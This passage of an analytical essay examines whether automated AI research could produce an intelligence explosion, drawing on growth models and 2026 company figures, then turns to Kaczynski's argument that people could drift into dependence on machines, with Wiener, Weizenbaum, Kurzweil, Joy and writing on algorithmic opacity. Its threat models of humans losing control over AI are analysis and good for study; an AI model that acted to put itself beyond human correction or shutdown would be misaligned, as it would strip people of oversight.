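Infinitely many doublings would fit into those 41 months. An older, simpler version of the argument, which Chalmers calls the "speed explosion", is the case where r is infinite. Computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and the designers run on the computers. On the assumption that no doubling is harder than the last, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years.

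No real system will reach infinity after 41 months. The assumption that each improvement takes effect at once would probably be the first to fail. When r is 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the eighth takes one, but training a large model from scratch takes months. The assumption that research effort rises in step with capability would also fail early, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers but leaves each researcher with fewer chips for experiments. Finally, r may not stay constant, since a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can only get twice as fast.

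The model is still useful because an explosion would not have to be infinite to matter. Ten doublings multiply capability by about a thousand, and it makes an enormous difference whether they take three years, ten years or a millennium.

### Ideas get harder to find

Economists' main reason for doubt is that research tends to get harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, so it halved every decade.

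These figures support an intelligence explosion better than they first appear to. Over about forty years, the density of chips doubled roughly twenty times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of researchers therefore brought nearly five doublings of density, so r was nearly 5. Moore's law did not lead to an explosion because people did most of the research, and their number did not double whenever the number of transistors did. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists' estimates imply an r of only about a third. If research effort had to double three times for every doubling of output, automation alone would not produce an explosion.

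An explosion fails only if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the supply of AI research. Showing that ideas get harder to find is therefore not enough to rule one out, because every case in the table already allows for that. Even when r is 2, each doubling needs 41 per cent more research than the last.

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) makes the broadest case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that the hypothesis depends on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defenders, Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not made them plausible. Besides the difficulty of finding ideas, he cites bottlenecks and the tendency of intelligence to grow more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to improve their ratings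 by steady amounts.

The chess example is a good objection to inferring exponential growth in intelligence from exponential growth in hardware, but it matters less to the model above. Even if an AI never became cleverer and only got cheaper to run, a company could run twice as many copies after each doubling, and more researchers usually make more discoveries. Thorstad's objection matters more if the hardest problems need a better mind rather than a larger number of ordinary ones, as Vinge suggested with his example of a dog thinking for a thousand years. Nobody knows how much of AI research involves such problems. Thorstad does refute Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

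The most optimistic estimates of r come from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) looked at how quickly research effort had improved AI algorithms and concluded that a feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a central value of 1.2. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

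A range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both values at which progress would slow down and values at which it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The middle value is only a little above the dividing line. At that value, if the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take more than six years. Davidson and Houlden project faster progress partly because they expect automation to speed up research severalfold at the outset, which shortens every doubling, including the first.

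Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research input. AI companies hired more researchers and also bought far more chips for their experiments. Crediting all the progress to the added researchers makes each one appear very productive, which raises the estimate of r. But some of the progress came from the added chips, which AI researchers could not multiply by writing better software.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

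Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on the final training runs for its products. Nearly all the rest went on experiments.

A shortage of chips can greatly slow an intelligence explosion. Suppose that doubling AI capability raises total research effort by only 41 per cent, because the additional AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. When r is 2, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate instead of exploding. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the one before.

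The same problem arises whenever AI speeds up only part of the work. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If programming takes up half of a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast programming would only double the project's speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the slowest part of Anthropic's process.

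Eth and Davidson reply that the bottlenecks from experiments and training runs would ease as software improved, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a model, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, or finish each training run in half the time.

The reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if they have to test each idea on the largest models. Some evidence suggests that they often have to. One study that Cunningham and colleagues discuss found that algorithms for the first stage of training had become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Many of the best ideas may help only with a great deal of computing power.

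Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. As long as A is smaller than T, better algorithms produce better AI. Once A is larger, further improvements add nothing until the company buys more chips. A burst of automated research would then end at the limit of the existing data centres. The paper also offers a more hopeful explanation of the evidence. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for and find other methods.

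Data could be another bottleneck. Some researchers think that most of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better training data. Companies can probably benefit from filtering out bad text only once, but AI may be able to create many new exercises for later models, most easily in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

Physical tests, such as the medical trials that Kurzweil's robots would need, are harder to avoid. Most AI research takes place on computers, so these tests would slow the research loop less than the spread of an explosion to the rest of science.

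More money could relieve several of these limits at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop to the technological one, in which better AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but that condition is demanding because those tasks are the hardest to automate.

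### How much AI research does AI do?

By 2026, AI was already contributing to AI research, but people used the term "recursive self-improvement" for different degrees of it. METR (2026) points out in a research note that some people apply the term whenever AI helps improve AI, others only when this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only when AI improves itself without people. AI has helped improve AI for years, but no company claims to have AI that improves itself without people.

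The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published an index of automation in its own research in September 2026. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

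Anthropic built the index by taking about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most specific level. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore measuring its own work and using its own product to assign the ratings. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss as rater bias, but the exact share is less reliable than the finding that it rose.

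The index also gives little information about speed. If Claude did the whole 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. The rest of the work has probably become faster too, since Claude helps with most of it, but the index does not show by how much. The number of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, does not show this either. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that more than 30,000 of them were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. If each had done as much as one human researcher, progress should have become vastly faster, but Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace.

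In early September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system is useful, but it does not set the research agenda. This claim, too, rests on the company's own measurements, and people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours.

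Cunningham and colleagues collected other measures of AI's contribution:

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Productivity gain from using AI, Anthropic staff | About fourfold | Staff's own estimates, April 2026 |
| Productivity gain from using AI, technical workers | 1.4-fold to twofold | Workers' own estimates, METR survey, 2026 |
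| Choosing between research decisions | Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |

Every row relies on a company's account of itself or on workers' impressions of their own productivity. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They used early 2025 models, so the result doesn't show how AI affects the speed of work in 2026, but it is still good reason not to take a fourfold gain at face value.

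The figures for code and computing have a different weakness. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and the 100-fold rise at OpenAI measures how much AI assistance the company uses, not what that assistance achieves. The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant to an explosion, because choosing what to try next is the part of research that people have found hardest to delegate. But a win rate of 64 per cent means that the human choice was still better in many cases. Detailed tests of AI research skills have also given mixed results. Models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often fail at complicated debugging.

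### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Fast progress is not in itself evidence of an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder, using a ratio similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If the ratio is above 1, each small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. Making researchers more productive in general speeds up progress but, in the simplest version of the model, leaves this ratio unchanged.

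AI has also had a great deal of help from outside the loop. The number of people working at leading AI companies has grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3. Rising inputs of that size can produce rapid exponential progress with no self-improvement at all. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would still accelerate if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to be greater than 1:

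- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort;
- the percentage gain in research effort from 1 per cent more AI capability;
- the percentage gain in capability from 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.

The first quantity is the same as r, applied to the efficiency of algorithms. The paper estimates it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converts the score to an exponential scale. On that scale, the third quantity is about 6.5. The second quantity therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

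The best available evidence falls short of that threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9 per cent to productivity. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase. The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high, so they conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun.

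This is the most careful estimate so far, but it depends heavily on the authors' assumption that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Other estimates they cite range from 2.5-fold for the first stage of training at the largest scale to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the lower figure raises the threshold to about 18 per cent a point. The higher figure lowers it to about 7 per cent, and then the fourfold gain would be enough.

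Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent change. The authors believe the effect is growing, and if the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold even on their assumptions. But if the true gain was only twofold, each of the 16 points added less than 5 per cent. The calculation is too rough to show how far away an explosion is, but it does show what companies should measure, including how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance.

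Two of the paper's authors say in the METR note that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Forecasters in a 2025 METR study thought one was unlikely. They estimated the chance that effective computing power, which combines more chips with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in progress unlikely because no flattening is visible. That is weak evidence, since growth on an S-curve also shows no obvious flattening until it is well advanced.

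### An explosion in what?

An acceleration could also be real but much narrower than the one Good described. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as making a program run faster, and much AI research consists of such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that people use in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could get better and better at optimising AI while its usefulness to a hospital or a law firm improved at an ordinary pace.

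Chalmers had allowed for this in 2010. His argument required only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about, such as doing science or making peace. It did not require a single quantity called intelligence. The strength of the link remains an open question, but he suspected that it would be strong enough to make an explosion interesting, partly because a superb designer who is bad at a task may still be able to build something that is good at it.

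A narrow acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient cuts the total computing power needed by just under half, and any large savings after that must come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. At first, a growth spurt would look much like an intelligence explosion to people inside the company.

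Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to build the next generation. There were signs of such reluctance in 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development in September, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of the year. But President Trump rejected new rules, and no company can slow down alone without falling behind. Chalmers had heard the same reasoning from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent an intelligence explosion, because doing so would make another country more likely to get there first.

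## How does a forecast of superior machines become a warning about dependence?

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is hopeful, but it includes a bleak description of life with superior machines. Under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", Kurzweil reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski in which people hand machines one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. The book does not name Kaczynski as the author until the next page.

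The passage comes from a manifesto against industrial society by Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber. He was a former mathematics professor who murdered three people and injured 23 others with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he promised to stop the killing if newspapers printed the manifesto. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published it jointly. His brother recognised the ideas, and the police arrested Kaczynski the following year.

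Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made Kaczynski's passage famous. In the autumn of 1998 he heard Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that people would fuse with robots, and Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that this passage troubled him most. One of Kaczynski's bombs had seriously injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. He called the crimes "murderous and, in my view, criminally insane", but admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". Joy seems right to judge the argument separately from the murders, which do not refute it and are not excused by it.

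The passage soon circulated outside both books. Slashdot's 2001 essay *AI and the Future* asked readers whether Kaczynski's account of growing dependence on machines or Kurzweil's account of merging with them was closer to reality.

### The argument in four steps

Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. He does not expect people to give up power on purpose, or the machines to seize it. He expects people to "drift" into dependence, in four steps, each of which rests on a premise of its own:

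1. *Machine decisions bring better results, so people delegate more of them.* The premise is that people can tell which results are better, and that those who refuse them fall behind.
2. *The system becomes too complex for people to run.* The premise is that the decisions become harder and more numerous, and that nobody keeps the old skills or a simpler method in use.
3. *Switching the machines off becomes ruinous.* The premise is that there is no substitute, such as trained staff, a rival system or enough time to withdraw gradually.
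4. *The machines are in effective control, although they never took it.* The premise is that people who cannot afford to switch a system off have no other way to control it.

The argument holds even without an intelligence explosion. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, an office that had found a program better than its staff at one job would still have a reason to delegate that job. Kaczynski therefore assumed more than he needed to when he supposed that machines would be better at everything. The argument also holds if the machines aren't hostile and don't want anything.

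Joy read the passage as an example of unintended consequences, which he connected to Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. Another example is the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria. But the argument also holds if nothing goes wrong, because the more reliable a machine is, the faster people delegate to it and the less reason they have to practise the work themselves.

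The fourth step is the weakest, because people can depend on a kind of machine without being under the control of any particular one. Modern cities cannot do without electricity, but their residents can change suppliers, vote for price controls and sue a company that cuts them off. People who depend on a machine lose control only if they also lose the ability to correct it, give it different goals or replace it. This is one reason it matters whether anyone can follow how a system reaches its decisions.

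The third step, Kaczynski's claim that turning the machines off would amount to suicide, is also an exaggeration for most single systems, though it could be true of a society that had delegated everything. A person or institution is dependent on a system if they could not stop using it without a loss they are unwilling or unable to bear. People may be unwilling to bear a loss far too small to destroy them, so dependence can start much earlier than Kaczynski's claim suggests.

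Kaczynski also thought that if people kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would hold that control and would no longer need anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate the rest of humanity, let them die out, or look after them as "good shepherds" and give them harmless hobbies. This differs from the argument about dependence because it concerns the power of some people over others and requires machines that can do nearly all human work. But both could be true if a few people owned the systems everyone else depended on.

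### A faulty system that is too expensive to leave

A simple example with invented figures shows how an institution could become trapped without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose an agency lets a program decide benefit claims and is better off by 10 a year than if its staff decided them. Over time, the staff retire, move on or forget how to do the work. Rebuilding their skill costs 5 for every year the agency has delegated the decisions.

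Then a fault appears that nobody can repair and that costs 30 a year. The program still brings in 10, so keeping it now loses 20 a year. The agency budgets three years ahead, so it compares a loss of 60 with the cost of rebuilding.

| Years delegated | Total gained before the fault | Cost of withdrawing | Cost of keeping the program for three years | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 60 | Withdraw |
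| 8 | 80 | 40 | 60 | Withdraw |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 | No difference |
| 16 | 160 | 80 | 60 | Keep |

Withdrawing the program is worth the cost only if the fault appears before year 12. If it appears later, the agency keeps a program it knows is harmful. By its next budget three years later, rebuilding costs 15 more, so the same comparison gives the agency an even stronger reason to keep the program. If the fault appears just after year 12, the losses cancel the entire gain of 120 in about six years.

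The short budget period contributes as much to the agency's dependence as the program does. If an agency plans H years ahead, keeping the program costs 20H and withdrawing costs 5 for each year it has delegated, so withdrawing is cheaper until year 4H. An agency that planned ten years ahead would still withdraw in year 39, while one that planned only one year ahead would be stuck from year 4.

Delegating may still have been sensible. An agency that withdraws in year 12 has gained 120 and pays 60, so it is 60 better off than if it had never used the program. The loss comes from staying with the program. The agency could also insure itself by spending 2 a year to keep some staff in practice. If this held the cost of rebuilding at 10, the agency would still gain 8 a year and could afford to leave at any time. However, the spending would look wasteful in every year without a fault.

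Real institutions may be worse off than this agency, which knows about the fault and what it costs, and can withdraw without asking anyone else. If a bank and a tax office had built their own programs around the agency's decisions, they would have to change those programs too. But the example describes one expensive mistake, and it would take many connected mistakes to amount to Kaczynski's "suicide".

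### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Kaczynski's argument resembles an earlier one by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, discusses machines that learn, such as a draughts program that improved until it could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener denied that people are safe from a machine merely because they built it. They can criticise what it does, but if it works much faster than they do, the criticism may come too late to matter.

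Wiener argued that people could lose control of machines because machines act too fast, whereas Kaczynski argued that they could lose it because giving machines up would do too much harm. On Wiener's account, even people who could safely switch a machine off may lose control of it, because the damage is done before they understand what is happening. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its staff could stop the program at any moment, but they first had to work out what was wrong.

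Wiener also worried about machines that pursue the wrong goal. A machine that plays a war game by badly chosen rules might sacrifice the country's survival to win "a nominal victory on points." Four years later, in *God & Golem, Inc.*, he turned to decisions in which friend and enemy are hard to tell apart. In an extract that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he asks what happens when people have to leave such decisions to a machine they do not fully understand.

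Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the 1960s, came closer to the dependence argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He argued that a computer becomes indispensable once an institution has built so much around it that removing it would wreck the rest. Bringing in a computer could therefore be an "irreversible commitment", even if the buyers thought they were only getting a better tool. In his view, American government and business had not needed computers to survive after the Second World War, but they adopted them eagerly and came to need them as they grew into forms that only computers could manage.

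Weizenbaum also showed that the second step does not depend on intelligent machines. The large systems of his day were ordinary software, far less capable than any machine Kurzweil or Kaczynski had in mind. Teams of programmers wrote them over many years, and most of those programmers had left by the time the systems were in full use. By then, no person or small group could understand the whole program.

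Events of the past fifty years support Weizenbaum only in part. Institutions still cannot do without computers, but they have replaced nearly all the computers and most of the programs they used in 1976. Some banks and government departments still run code from that period because replacing it is expensive and risky. Dependence on computers in general has lasted much better than dependence on any particular system, which again suggests that Kaczynski's fourth step is too simple.

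Weizenbaum's remedy was to keep some decisions away from computers, however well they might perform. He thought a computer should not act as a judge or a psychiatrist, because such work requires an understanding of human life that a machine cannot have. He openly accepted the drawback that, if the machine does decide better, some people will get worse decisions because a human made them.

### Does merging with the machines solve the problem?

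Kurzweil largely accepts the warning that people will lose the ability to switch the machines off, since he dismissed as an illusion the idea that humans have a hand "on the plug". But he does not regard this loss as a defeat.

Kurzweil points out that a "human-machine civilization" already exists. People and their tools have long developed together, so the next intelligence will continue human civilisation instead of replacing it. He also expects people to merge with the machines, which would remove the separation that makes dependence frightening. People need their memory to live a normal life, but they don't feel controlled by it. In the same way, a decision made by a machine that is part of a person would be that person's own decision.

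Merging with machines would also help answer the second step in Kaczynski's argument. A person with a greatly expanded mind might be able to follow decisions too complex for anyone alive today. This would work as long as the system's complexity did not grow as fast as people's ability to understand it.

The first reason is true, but it describes dependence without showing that it is harmless. Kurzweil (2000) even used Kaczynski's metaphor in *Promise + Peril*, where he wrote that relinquishing technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". The two men disagreed completely about whether the outcome was good, but they held similar views on whether people could get out of it.

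The second reason is that Kurzweil expects some people to remain unenhanced rather than merge with machines. He tells them that superhuman intelligences will appear to be their "transcendent servants", meeting all their needs with a trivial share of the machines' power. This future is much like the one in which Kaczynski's good shepherds look after everyone else, but Kurzweil welcomes it. Wiener had already seen a problem with such servants. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

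People who would rather not merge may also have little choice. If enhanced people do better work, refusing becomes harder every year, just as withdrawing did for the agency. Merging seems hard to undo, though Kurzweil calls it "easily reversible" because the robots in the brain can all be told to leave. By his own arithmetic, once the machine part of a person's thinking is a thousand times as large as the biological part, anyone who sent the robots away would lose 99.9 per cent of their mind.

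A person merged with machines would also rely on whoever runs the shared system. Kurzweil himself asks "who is controlling the nanobots?" and warns that a government, an extremist group or a clever individual could use them to watch people's thoughts and even control them. Ordinary software viruses could do the same through nanobots that people had chosen to install. He proposes regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted police surveillance as safeguards. These may work, but people would have to build and supervise them separately from the merger.

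Retinal implants have already created this kind of dependence on a small scale. More than 350 people received them from Second Sight, an American company that stopped supporting the devices after it ran into financial trouble. These people depended on the company to maintain a device inside their bodies, and IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that some had lost their artificial sight when the implant failed and they could not get it repaired.

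Timing is the most serious difficulty. Kurzweil predicts human-level machines sixteen years before the merger. Governments and companies could spend those years delegating decisions to machines at least as capable as their staff, who would still be ordinary humans. The invented agency was stuck after twelve years. The gap will be even longer if brain technology arrives late, which seems likely.

When Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He is probably right, and people who grow up with a new technology may sincerely prefer it. But gradual change is also how the agency became trapped, since no single year of delegation looked like a decision to give up control.

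### Could people give up the dangerous technology?

Joy did not think merger was an answer, because he doubted that a person downloaded into a machine would still be human. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by restricting the search for certain kinds of knowledge.

By that point in his essay, however, Joy was mainly discussing a different danger: he feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would create things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single self-copying robot or engineered virus could become billions. Most replies to Joy therefore deal with self-replication, and the dependence argument that first alarmed him received much less attention.

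His best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which led to the international ban of 1972. He admitted that a ban on technologies with so many commercial uses would be harder to verify. The precedent is also less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

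Kurzweil took the dangers seriously. He wrote in *Promise + Peril* that he had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and that he often defended Joy against critics who doubted that such technologies were feasible. His case against relinquishment was about how much to give up:

- *All technology*, as Kaczynski wanted. Kurzweil considered this neither desirable nor feasible, because most people in the past lived short, poor and precarious lives, and many still do.
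- *Whole fields*, such as nanotechnology. He argued that a field of this kind is the result of many separate projects and cannot be cut out of the rest of science. A ban would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.
- *Particular dangerous designs.* He supported this "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could refuse to build machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, or make every machine obtain its copying instructions from a secure central server.

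He quoted Kaczynski again to show that technology's benefits and dangers cannot be separated. In this passage, Kaczynski argued that society cannot keep modern medicine and discard the technology behind it. Kurzweil agreed with him but thought the benefits were worth the risks. Max More, who led a movement for improving human beings through technology, was harsher about relinquishment. His *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* called it a "utopian fantasy" that would become a dystopia if anyone tried to enforce it.

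The argument about driving research underground is strong when a small laboratory can do the work in secret, but weaker when the technology requires enormous factories or data centres, which are hard to hide. Kurzweil's favourite success story, computer viruses, has a different weakness. He estimated that the damage viruses do is less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, and in his 2001 essay he added that nobody would suggest doing away with computers because of them. That is a sound reason to keep using computers, but the agency made the same comparison every year and left out the growing difficulty of reversing its decision.

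Banning research would not prevent dependence, because dependence comes from using a technology, not from knowing how to build it. Fine-grained relinquishment is more promising if people apply it to uses as well as designs. Weizenbaum in effect proposed this when he argued that certain decisions should be left to people.

### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of information technology, responded to Joy in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They accepted that he had raised important questions but said he had viewed technology too narrowly. Joy had written that people were entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". Brown and Duguid replied that courts, regulators, professions, protest movements and markets were the brakes, and that they shape a technology while it shapes them.

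Forecasts about technology have been wrong before. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon power houses and cars and do away with social classes. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European regulators and consumers turned against it. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from it and faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the maize contaminated other crops.

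Some of their other arguments have not lasted. They wrote that computer science was "almost as far as it ever was" from a machine with the language ability or common sense of a five-year-old, a claim that language models have made untenable. They also reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing people at zero on a scale from zero to five, a rating that now looks badly overconfident. Their main argument does not depend on either claim, because social pressure can affect capable technologies as well as weak ones.

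A bigger problem is that Brown and Duguid's examples mostly concern technologies that people rejected *before* they had come to rely on them. European shoppers could refuse modified food because they had plenty of other food. On computer viruses, Brown and Duguid were reassured that users could disconnect or "simply shut down" as a last resort. But in a note to the same passage, they conceded that rich societies had become "remarkably dependent" on their networks, and the option of shutting down isn't much comfort to a society that depends on them. The institutions they expected to restrain a technology may also be unable to do without it.

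A society can sometimes give up a technology long after adopting it. Germany got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last reactors in 2023. It had other sources of power, the withdrawal took more than twenty years and cost a great deal, and Germans still argue about whether it was wise. To have the same option for automated decisions, a society would have to maintain an alternative, for example by requiring an agency to keep enough trained staff to take over from its program. Such a rule would be a modest example of the new institutions that Brown and Duguid called for to deal with new technologies. It would cost the agency in the example 2 a year.

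## Why does it matter if nobody can follow how an algorithm decides?

People who depend on a machine can keep control of it as long as they can correct it, but a decision is hard to correct when nobody understands it. A system is opaque when the people who use it, oversee it or are subject to it cannot understand why it gave a particular output. A system can be opaque without being intelligent. A bank customer may have no way to learn why a simple formula turned her down, and an engineer may be unable to explain the spam filter he built.

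### Secrecy, skill and machine learning

Customers and engineers need different kinds of help to understand an algorithm's decisions. In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, gives three reasons why algorithms can be opaque: companies or governments deliberately keep them secret, people lack the technical skill to understand them, and machine learning is by nature hard to follow.

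Secrecy is the easiest to remedy, at least in principle. Credit-scoring companies treat their formulas as trade secrets, and tax offices hide the warning signs they look for so that cheats cannot avoid them. A law can make the companies and tax offices disclose their methods to the public or, where there is a good reason for secrecy, to an auditor or a court.

Publishing an algorithm does little for people who lack technical skill. If a government published the program that calculates housing benefit, most claimants still could not read it. Schools can teach more people to program, but it is more practical to have enough lawyers, journalists and advisers who can read code on other people's behalf.

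Even experts cannot always follow how a machine learning system decides. A spam filter, one of Burrell's examples, learns from thousands of emails that people have sorted. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a new email and blocks the email if the total is too high. An engineer can print the whole list of weights and still see no obvious reason why an ordinary word such as "our" counts heavily towards spam. The available remedies are to use a simpler model, test the system's behaviour on many cases, or keep machine learning out of decisions that require reasons.

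There is often more than one reason why nobody can follow an algorithm's decisions, and an organisation may prefer to blame the wrong one. For example, a lender may say that its model is too complex to explain when it is actually unwilling to explain it.

### From rule by experts to rule by algorithms

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the Irish legal philosopher John Danaher argues that algorithms people can't follow can make government less legitimate even when they improve its results. He defines algocracy as government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in and understand public decisions. He sets aside the possibility that machines might seize power and use it for their own ends. He writes about the ordinary software that public bodies already use, so his argument doesn't depend on a Singularity or an intelligence explosion.

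Danaher also separates opacity from what he calls hiddenness, the privacy concern that organisations collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent. A citizen who has willingly given the tax office all her records has no such concern, but she may still be unable to understand why its program chose her for an audit.

He builds on an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best:

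1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge the legitimacy of public procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising the better outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. Authority should therefore go to an elite of experts.

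Estlund presents this as a threat and rejects the conclusion. He thinks a government also owes people reasons they can understand and accept, and experts cannot always put what they know into such reasons.

Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place. If a program finds tax evaders more accurately than inspectors do, the same reasoning favours giving it the authority. But its workings may be even harder to understand than an expert's judgement, which leads to his own argument:

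1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in public decisions and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

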